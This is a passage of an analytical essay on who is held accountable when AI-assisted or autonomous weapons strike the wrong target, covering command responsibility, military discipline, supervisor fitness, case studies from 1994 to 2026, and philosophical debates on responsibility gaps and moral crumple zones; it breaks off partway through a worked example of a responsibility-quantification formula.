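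In *Command Responsibility*, Miller, a US Army lawyer, would use the doctrine to define "meaningful human control" as whatever control a commander needs in order to command responsibly. Commanders would have to be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, explain this to their forces, limit at least where and when the weapon operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

He illustrates this with an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes other vehicles for them slightly more often than a human would. A commander could confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. In a more crowded area, she might need a human to supervise the weapon. If the enemy could jam the link to the supervisor, the commander should also be able to decide beforehand whether the weapon will keep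 attacking or stop when it loses contact.

Miller proposes that senior officers with access to technical experts examine the choices that led to a mistaken strike. If headquarters had given the commander the wrong error rate, officers there might be disciplined for training her badly. If she should have realised the figure was wrong, she might be criminally liable.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, has objected that a weapon could do something unforeseeable even after its commander had taken every reasonable precaution, and nobody would then be liable. Miller replies that this can happen only once, because the commander will know about the danger the next time. He compares the weapon to a guided bomb that goes astray because of an unexpected fault. The first miss probably does not violate the law of war, but a commander who keeps using that type of bomb without investigating may be violating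 it.

This reply works for a fault that recurs. But Bo and colleagues quote research for the United Nations which found that even exceptionally reliable systems may occasionally fail very unpredictably, because they can fail in so many ways. A drone that confuses a car with a truck in March might confuse a tractor with a rocket launcher in April, and each commander could say that nobody had seen that mistake before. Miller also admits that investigators often cannot work out why an AI system acted as it did. He thinks that without an explanation, commanders would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

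A more basic objection is that Miller treats the weapon's mistake almost like a subordinate's crime, which it is not on the usual reading of the law. His three conditions are therefore more useful as a design standard, and as a basis for disciplining careless commanders, than for convicting them of war crimes. They also concern control over the weapon, so a commander could meet all three even with an exhausted supervisor at the console.

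### Military discipline

Armies can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, a service member is guilty of dereliction of duty if they had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. If the unit's procedures required the supervisor to compare two camera views before approving a target, skipping that step could be enough, even if nobody died.

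A death can also lead to a charge of negligent homicide. Under American military law, this charge requires only simple negligence, meaning that the supervisor took less care than a reasonable person would have. Prosecutors must also show that the killing was unlawful and that the negligence caused it. The defence would argue that the rules of engagement allowed the strike and that anyone else with the same information would have approved the target.

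Most armies can also act without a trial. A commander can relieve the supervisor of the post, issue a reprimand or write a bad evaluation. These measures usually need less proof than a conviction and can still end a career. After the 2003 F-18 shootdown, for example, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Such measures are quick and flexible, but they leave much to the discretion of superiors, who may have set the pace that caused the mistake and may prefer to blame the supervisor.

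### Dividing the duties beforehand

It is easier to hold someone accountable for neglecting a duty if everyone knew whose duty it was. Bo and colleagues describe two views of who must make the judgements that the law requires for an attack. On one view, a single person, such as the commander, must make them all. On the other, the whole chain of command shares responsibility for making them. The first view gives investigators an obvious person to question. But a commander depends heavily on choices that other people made earlier, such as what a drone's software counts as a military truck, and may have no realistic way to check them.

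Some of those people may work for private companies. A company's conduct counts as the state's if its engineers acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. Otherwise, the state may be responsible only for its own failures, such as not reviewing the weapon properly. An engineer who deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians could be guilty of a war crime, but it is less clear when a careless one could be.

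Bo and colleagues urge states to specify who should do what, when and where, and what knowledge and care they expect from each person. For the drone, the developers might have to report how often it mistakes cars for trucks in poor light, the commander to choose the area and hours of the patrol, and the supervisor to check each vehicle. Investigators could then compare each person's conduct with their stated duties. They might also be able to use the drone's digital logs, although the software's reasoning may remain opaque.

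By September 2024, 54 states had endorsed a non-binding declaration in which they promised to make sure that their personnel use military AI with "appropriate care", a phrase also used in Directive 3000.09. West interprets appropriate care as making a conscious decision for the particular situation, which would rule out approving a target out of habit. That decision would be informed by how the system works, what training the person has had, what they know about the target and its surroundings, and what the law requires.

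West thinks armies can meet this standard through predictability, training and discipline. For predictability, she draws on Peter Margulies's idea of "dynamic diligence", under which a unit continuously monitors the weapon, adapts it to changing conditions and can shut it down at any time. The unit would limit where, when and on what scale it uses the weapon, test it regularly and review its performance after missions. Training would teach soldiers to resist automation bias under realistic stress. Commanders would promptly and openly punish failures to follow the law, including during exercises.

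She denies that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. Many civilian deaths in war are not crimes, whatever the weapon. She argues that when a hardware fault or an unforeseeable software error causes a death and no human was at fault, the lack of a criminal conviction is not unusual, and the state can still be responsible for the error.

West says a commander will be liable if a war crime follows any of three failures: not reasonably understanding the weapon, authorising its use unlawfully, or not meeting the duties of command after something went wrong. Coco's analysis suggests that this is too simple, because a careless approval may not be a war crime.

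Her comparison with other weapons is more persuasive. A soldier with a rifle who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter has the same defence as our drone supervisor, so AI does not create a new defence. But it could make this defence available much more often if supervisors approve large numbers of targets they have barely examined.

### If the supervisor was exhausted or ill

Suppose the supervisor had been awake for two days and the commander knew this. The strike would still count as the state's own act, and the supervisor's lack of sleep could only weaken the state's position. If a rested supervisor was available, the victims' government could argue that using one was a feasible precaution and that the army had failed to take constant care to spare civilians.

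Exhaustion is not a separate defence to a war crime, but it makes a supervisor's claim of an honest mistake easier to believe. In a negligence case, the defence would say that a careful person who was that tired might have made the same mistake, and the prosecution would ask why the supervisor stayed at the console. A supervisor who hid their exhaustion might be negligent for taking the shift at all, whereas one who reported it and was ordered to stay would have a much better defence.

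Mental illness can excuse a supervisor entirely, but the legal tests are strict. Under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, a mental disease or defect must have destroyed the person's capacity to understand what they were doing or that it was unlawful, or their capacity to control their conduct. American military law requires a severe mental disease or defect that left the defendant unable to appreciate the nature or wrongfulness of the act, and the defendant must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Depression or post-traumatic stress would rarely meet either test, even if it seriously affected the supervisor's concentration.

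In a war crimes trial, a supervisor who honestly mistook the car for a truck would not normally need this defence, because the prosecutor could not prove intent. It matters more for a supervisor who knew that the people in the car were civilians but killed them because of a delusion. Under the Rome Statute, intoxication can also excuse a person whose capacity it destroyed, but not someone who chose to get drunk if they knew they would probably commit a crime as a result, or ignored that risk.

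The commander's knowledge makes little difference to command responsibility. If the exhausted supervisor made an honest mistake, there was no underlying crime, even if the commander knew about the exhaustion. Knowing that someone is tired is also not the same as knowing that they are about to commit a war crime. The case for command responsibility is stronger with the delusional supervisor. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander's duty to prevent crimes extends to acts for which the subordinate has an excuse, so a commander who had heard the supervisor threaten to kill civilians might be liable for leaving them at the console. If the commander posted the supervisor there in order to get civilians killed, this argument would be unnecessary, because the Rome Statute covers people who commit a crime through someone else, even if that other person is not criminally responsible.

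Dereliction is the more realistic charge against an ordinary commander who left an exhausted supervisor on duty. West notes that military doctrine makes commanders responsible for the health and welfare of their units, and a prosecutor could try to build a case on that. But such a broad duty leaves room to argue about how tired is too tired. A written rule that supervisors must have, say, seven hours off before a shift would make the breach much easier to prove. So would a clause like the one in the nuclear reliability programme that makes commanders answerable for their people's fitness. A fitness standard might therefore change the commander's legal position more than the supervisor's.

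The commander might still have defences. If nobody else was qualified and an attack was under way, keeping the exhausted supervisor on duty might have been the least dangerous choice. In a homicide case, the prosecutor would also have to prove that the exhaustion contributed to the deaths, but a well-rested supervisor might have approved the same car in the same five seconds. A dereliction charge would not require that proof, because the offence is complete once the commander neglects the duty to relieve the supervisor, even if the drone never fires.

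## Who has been held to account in practice?

Military courts have seldom tried anyone for a mistaken attack. After most of the best-known errors, the people involved were reprimanded, lost a post, or faced no publicly known consequences. The main exception is an Iranian case in which a court sentenced a missile crew and its superiors to prison. Some of the cases below involved little automation, but they show how armed forces treat bad judgement when nobody can blame a machine.

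### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft used to direct other aircraft, was supposed to track friendly flights and warn the fighter pilots about them.

The AWACS crew had been in contact with the helicopters earlier, but nobody warned the lead F-15 pilot when he twice reported an unknown aircraft. He queried the helicopters electronically and got no clear reply identifying them as friendly, partly because the helicopters were using the wrong identification code for the zone. Both pilots then flew past to look. The leader mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters, his wingman did not contradict him, and each pilot shot one down.

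The officers on the AWACS had a job much like a weapon supervisor's, although no machine chose a target in this case. They watched a screen, had information that the shooters lacked, and could have stopped the attack by speaking up.

The Air Force charged the wingman with 26 counts of negligent homicide and five AWACS officers with dereliction of duty. It gave the lead pilot immunity in return for his testimony. After preliminary hearings, it dropped every case except the one against Captain Jim Wang, the senior director of the AWACS weapons team. A court martial acquitted him in June 1995.

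Several officers, some of them senior to the crews, also received written reprimands or admonitions. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, thought the service had been too lenient, especially since some of the officers' performance evaluations did not mention the shootdown. In August 1995 he disqualified members of both crews, including the two fighter pilots, from flying duties for at least three years, and he had the evaluations corrected.

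Fogleman's order resembles decertification from a nuclear reliability programme, except that it came 16 months after the shootdown and responded to what the officers had done. The accident board did find one problem that someone could have caught in advance. The AWACS mission crew commander had flown too little in the preceding months to count as currently qualified, a lapse in competence that his flying record would have shown.

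### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down flight 752 on 8 January 2020, minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops, and its air-defence crews expected retaliation. The weapon was a Tor-M1, a mobile launcher that detects and tracks aircraft by itself, but whose crew decides whether to fire.

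In its final report of March 2021, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization said that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be flying towards the city. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required him to wait for approval, but he fired without it and launched a second missile about half a minute later.

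This account comes from the state that shot the aircraft down. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens, appointed its own forensic team, but Iran did not give the team access to the launcher or the crew. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown. It blamed Iran's senior civil and military officials as well as the operator, mainly for leaving the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

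A military court in Tehran tried ten members of the armed forces. In April 2023 it sentenced the launcher's commander to 13 years in prison, of which he was reportedly to serve ten. The other nine, who included crew members and some of their superiors, received between one and three years.

Many of the victims' relatives rejected the trial, saying it protected more senior commanders. In July 2023 Canada, Britain, Sweden and Ukraine took Iran to the International Court of Justice, alleging among other things that it had failed to conduct an impartial prosecution. If these objections are right, the sentences are poor evidence of who was at fault. Iran's published findings covered alignment, communications and procedure, but not whether the crew were rested or otherwise fit for duty.

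### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been attacking the ships that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

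Automation played a larger part here than in 1994. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the electronic identification equipment and the Link 16 data network, which should have marked the jets as friendly. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch took over while the jets were returning, and that nobody had told the incoming sailors about the identification fault. Their screens showed the F/A-18s as unknown aircraft.

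Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed the crew's "expectation and false belief" that both of its systems were working. The crew also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that sailors at several levels relied too much on the ship's technology and failed to voice concerns. After a radio call of "Stop shooting at us," the carrier group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

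The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation a year later. The investigators put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation, and that his team did not help him improve it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was supposed to defend. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he too had failed, because he had not properly assessed how much risk had built up in the group.

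Captain Justin Hodges gave up command on 30 January 2025, but it is unclear whether this was a punishment, and it should not be counted as one without better evidence. Air Force Times and TWZ both say that the Navy "relieved" him, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and routine handovers. Navy officials said at the time that the handover was on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025), and The Washington Times says that he had completed a standard two-year tour.

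A senior Navy officer told reporters that "accountability actions were taken across all the operators involved", but said he felt no obligation to publish them. The Navy is sometimes more open. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) states that the Navy removed the Truman's captain after a collision with a merchant ship because it had lost confidence in him. It gives no comparable information about the Gettysburg. Because of this secrecy, other captains cannot learn what conduct the Navy punished, and the men who were shot at were already upset about what they saw as a lack of accountability.

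The equipment's makers have faced no known penalty. The identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy says it has invested more than $55 million correcting this and other defects in the Aegis combat system. The companies involved helped fix the software.

The investigators also briefly noted that crew fatigue may have played a role, according to Ubirata Online, a Brazilian news site. The published accounts do not include how long anyone on watch had been awake.

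### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan involved familiar weapons and very little autonomy. On 3 October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. The crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list of protected sites. Their targeting system directed them to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched a description of the intended target and chose the hospital.

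General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said fatigue and the high pace of operations contributed to the strike. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, members of the aircrew and soldiers on the ground. The measures ranged from counselling and reprimands to removal from command, and nobody faced criminal charges. The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but the military concluded that the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

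On 29 August 2021, a drone crew and analysts followed a white car in Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an Islamic State bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. A drone strike then killed him and nine others, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. In December 2021 the Pentagon announced it would punish nobody.

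Eight hours of watching did not prevent the error, because the analysts fitted each new observation into their theory about the driver. The government responded mainly with organisational changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to prevent civilian harm.

### The school in Minab

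On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

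The US government has published no findings about the school strike in Iran. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike, would lead an investigation, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. People briefed on the inquiry told the New York Times about a preliminary internal finding that the US military was responsible. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) described this in March as the Pentagon accepting responsibility. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump had suggested that Iran was to blame.

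Officials told reporters that the full report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

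What outsiders know about the causes comes largely from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times article. They described a series of errors:

1. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Builders had walled it off by about 2017, but the main military database still listed the site as a Guard facility.
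2. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to that database.
3. The White House wanted an overwhelming first assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That left less time to finalise each target.
4. Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System, software made by the company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. It emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
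5. Nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had left the group out of their work.

On this account, people, not AI, mistook a school for a military base. They had classified the site years earlier, and the software helped carry their error through the process faster. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes with Maven. Some staff also expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. This is a form of automation bias in which people trust a machine to make a check it may not be built to make.

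Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The addition suggests that the staff had wanted something useful and achievable, but it does not prove that Palantir had promised it before the strike.

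Psychological screening would have done little to prevent the errors the officials described. The analyst spotted the problem in 2019, so at least one person's judgement was sound. Even a rested and healthy reviewer who saw only the database entry would have taken the site for a Revolutionary Guard facility.

United Nations investigators reached a much harsher public conclusion, saying in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that its failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they saw "reasonable grounds" for concluding that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking indiscriminately, both in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd that killed 22 people. Their report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would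 need to convict a particular officer.

The Pentagon has not announced any disciplinary action. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so some of them have had to explain themselves in private. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth in October about an "apparent lack of action and accountability". The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release, but neither measure would require the Pentagon to punish anyone.

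### Other inquiries from the war with Iran

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six aircrew survived, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

A missile battery may not have been involved. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet. In that case the error would be a pilot's, as in 1994, and would reveal little about people who supervise air-defence systems. Central Command declined to comment because of its investigation. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional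 Research Service listed all three jets as friendly-fire losses in September, but that establishes only the type of loss. Neither government appears to have published a cause or announced any discipline.

The US Army has completed an inquiry into the opposite failure, in which the defences missed a real threat. On 1 March, an Iranian drone that radar had not detected killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 20 minutes after they heard the all-clear. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the unredacted parts of the inquiry recommend no discipline, although soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about the port's weak defences.

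### Where the punishment fell

The table compares the mistaken attacks. The last column covers only what investigators or officials have made public.

| Case | Part played by automation | Main error | Who was investigated | Known consequences | Was fitness examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Small; identification equipment gave no clear friendly reply | Pilots misidentified the helicopters; radar crew gave no warning | Pilots, radar crew and superiors | One court martial and acquittal; reprimands; crew members barred from flying | One officer's qualification had lapsed |
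| Kunduz, 2015 | Small; targeting system pointed to a field | Crew chose the wrong building | Aircrew, ground force and headquarters | Administrative measures against 16 people | Fatigue named as a factor |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Moderate; misaligned launcher tracked the airliner | Operator misread the track and fired without approval | Crew and superiors | Prison sentences for ten people | No public finding |
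| Kabul, 2021 | Small | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | Everyone involved in the strike decision | None | No public finding |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Large; identification and data systems failed | Captain fired on friendly jets | Captain, crew and carrier group | Undisclosed action against operators | Fatigue mentioned as a possible factor |
| Minab, 2026 | Large, according to unnamed officials | Outdated target data went unchecked | Central Command staff; report unpublished | None announced | No public finding |
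| F-15Es, 2026 | Unknown | Kuwaiti forces fired on friendly jets | Unknown; inquiry announced | None announced | No public finding |

The Vincennes and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 bring the total to ten cases. People who operated or directly supervised the weapon were penalized in four of them: the Black Hawks, Kunduz, flight 752 and the Gettysburg. More senior officers are also known to have been penalized in the first three, but it is unclear whether the Gettysburg's captain was punished. The F-18 shootdown of 2003 would be a fifth case if the Army followed its board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director. Nobody received a lasting penalty in the Vincennes, Tornado and Kabul cases. No outcome is public for Minab or the F-15Es in Kuwait.

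No designer or manufacturer is known to have been punished in any of the ten cases, even where investigators found serious technical faults. The usual response to a bad display or a software defect was to correct it.

Ten cases are far too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample. Most are American, partly because the United States publishes more of its investigations than many countries do. All of them became famous, so the sample leaves out errors that no one investigated, such as a mistaken strike in a remote village. The true share of errors that go unpunished is therefore probably higher. The counts also depend on what governments disclose.

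With that caution, the number of deaths does not seem to explain who was punished. The Vincennes shootdown killed 290 people and no one was left with even a censure, while the Gettysburg incident killed no one and the Navy says it acted against all the operators involved. Breaches of procedure explain the punishments somewhat better. The Iranian operator fired without approval, some of those involved at Kunduz broke the rules of engagement, and the Navy said key members of the Gettysburg's crew had not followed the proper steps. By contrast, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had done what its instructors taught, and the inspector general found no breach of the law in the Kabul strike. But the armed forces usually decide both whether someone broke a rule and whether to punish them, so a service that wants to discipline an officer may look harder for a breach.

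Officials mentioned fatigue after Kunduz and the Gettysburg, but none of the published penalties in the ten cases was for leaving an exhausted person on duty. If punishment depends on breaches of procedure, the lack of written rest rules may partly explain why.

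## Is it fair to blame the supervisor, and does certification change that?

An army can punish a supervisor according to its rules and still treat them unfairly, because someone who broke a procedure does not always deserve blame for the deaths that followed. Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame only if they had control over what happened, knew or should have known the relevant facts, and had a fair chance to act differently.

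In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) applies much the same conditions to people who work with military AI. On her account, someone who was coerced or unable to act is not to blame. Someone who was badly informed is also not to blame, unless they kept themselves from finding out.

The drone supervisor in the earlier example took five seconds to approve a strike on a civilian car that the drone had classified as a military truck. The supervisor had control in one sense, since withholding approval would have saved the four people inside. If the supervisor could have watched the car for another minute, not knowing it was civilian is a poor excuse. But if the drone would have sent ten more requests in that minute, and the commander expected a prompt answer to each, the supervisor hardly had a fair chance to check.

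### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets these conditions. He says that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which explains what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

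A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

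Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whether the designers, the commander or the machine would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what we would normally call a war crime. In a passage quoted by Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, he argues that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fairly we can blame the people who designed it or ordered its use. Nobody can punish the machine. An army could insist on blaming the commander, but it would sometimes hold an officer "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". According to *Punishing Robots*, a reply to Sparrow, he concludes that such weapons lack moral and legal legitimacy if nobody can fairly be held responsible for their crimes.

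Putting a supervisor at the console might close the responsibility gap, since somebody would then have approved every shot or declined to stop it. Matthias considered a similar solution for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, in which a human expert would check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He points out that hospitals would use the machine precisely where they had no expert, and that nobody would need it if an expert were always there to check it.

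That argument fits a Patriot battery using automatic mode against ballistic missiles. It is less convincing for software that proposes targets, which can save analysts weeks of searching even if they examine each proposal thoroughly. A supervisor can therefore close the gap when there is time and information to check the machine's work, but otherwise the army is only deciding in advance whom to blame.

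Critics of the gap argument reply that we can trace blame back to earlier decisions. A drunk driver who passes out at the wheel has no control when he crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink and then drive. Similarly, we might blame an engineer who never tested the drone in poor light, an official who bought it anyway, or a commander who sent it over a busy road. Matthias himself accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

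His argument also applies only to machines that change their own rules. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado followed fixed criteria that people had written too broadly, so its designers could not blame the mistake on anything the machine had learned. Human Rights Watch (2015) argued that it would usually be unreasonable to punish programmers who neither intended nor foresaw a robot's wrongful acts. That is a good argument against a criminal conviction, but we can still blame programmers for careless testing.

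Tracing works less well when many people each made a small mistake. Suppose the engineers accepted an error rate that was reasonable for open desert, the sales brochure omitted it, and a commander who had read only the brochure used the drone near a town, where it killed people. Perhaps none of them deserves much blame for the deaths. As Devitt notes, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. One response is to blame the army as a whole. Devitt treats military organisations as morally responsible, but acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. An organisation can still explain its actions, compensate the victims and change its procedures, which is much of what we want from accountability.

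Sometimes the weapon will kill the wrong person even though everyone took reasonable care. Whether this counts against the weapon depends on how many killings that are nobody's fault we are willing to accept in war. Someone who already accepts that a guided bomb can miss its target because of an undetectable fault will find Sparrow's argument less troubling, at least while such failures are rare. If they happened every week, the decision to keep using the weapon would deserve blame.

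### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worried that there would be nobody we could fairly blame, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that we will blame whoever was nearest. A "moral crumple zone" is a human operator who takes the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

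One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room's instruments misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times was blaming human error. The presidential commission found deeper problems with the plant's management and design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

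Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

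A weapon supervisor's job is closer to that of the safety driver in the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off while the software was driving. Devitt adds that the driver was on her phone, and Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one the year before. I think the driver deserved some of the blame, since she could have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. But Uber had left her alone with a dull task for hundreds of miles, and researchers have known since the 1940s that people in such jobs stop paying attention.

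Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and both the press and plaintiffs blamed its manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and Elish points out that the public learned about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. This timing suggests that a supervisor is more likely to get a fair hearing if officials wait for a technical investigation before assigning blame.

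Elish writes mainly about press coverage and public perceptions, and a few famous accidents cannot show how often operators become crumple zones. The military record supports only part of her argument, since several crews received no lasting penalty while some senior officers did. But no designer or manufacturer is known to have been penalized, which fits her claim that the technology tends to escape blame.

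### Bad, mad and cooked apples

Devitt's chapter, which also appears in Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), sorts soldiers involved in civilian deaths into types of "apples". She takes the first two from the scholar Neta Crawford. "Bad apples" deliberately kill civilians, while "mad apples" have lost the ability to make sound decisions in war. Crawford thinks armies are too quick to use these explanations, which hide the harm that comes from rules of engagement, standard procedures and the stresses of war.

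Devitt adds the term "cooked apples" for good soldiers whom an army has put in an impossible position, for example by giving them an AI system's recommendations with too little time or information to question them. These soldiers may take the blame for a mistake that was mostly not theirs. They may also blame themselves more than they deserve and suffer moral injury.

These categories leave out the healthy supervisor in a workable job who doesn't bother to check. The table adds this case and shows how the conditions of blame apply to all four.

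| Supervisor | What went wrong | Do they deserve blame? | Would fitness screening help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Meant to kill civilians | Yes | Only if there were warning signs |
| Mad | Illness or strain had destroyed their judgement | Usually not, unless they hid the problem | Sometimes |
| Cooked | The system left too little time, information or authority | Little or none | No |
| Careless | Could have checked, but did not | Yes | Rarely |

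Real cases do not always fit one row. A supervisor whose commander keeps them awake for two days may be both mad and cooked. Devitt presents the punishments after the Kunduz hospital attack as an example of a crumple zone, because nobody at higher levels took responsibility for the systems behind the error. This is only partly convincing, since a general was among those disciplined. Her argument is stronger when applied to the equipment and procedures that let the crew take off without its list of protected sites.

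Devitt suggests that researchers look for cooked apples before a weapon enters service by interviewing operators about particular decisions. They would ask when operators felt free to use their own judgement, when they felt capable of making the decision, and when they stopped feeling responsible. The answers could reveal a step at which everybody defers to the machine. But people can feel responsible for something they could not have changed, or feel innocent after carelessly approving a bad target, so an army would also need to measure what supervisors do.

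### Measuring the supervisor's share

Douer and Meyer (2018) try to quantify responsibility in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties assigned to the operator, from causal responsibility, how much the operator influences the outcome, and their model measures only causal responsibility.

It asks how well we could predict the outcome if we knew everything the machine had measured and recommended. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the human. For a weapon that classifies targets, the human's share is:

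share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Y* is the machine's recommendation and *Z* is the outcome, strike or no strike. The entropy *H*(*Z*) measures how uncertain the outcome is, from 0 bits when it is certain to 1 bit when a strike and no strike are equally likely. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty left once we know the recommendation.

Suppose the machine recommends striking in half of all cases and holding fire in the other half, and the supervisor rejects 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation.

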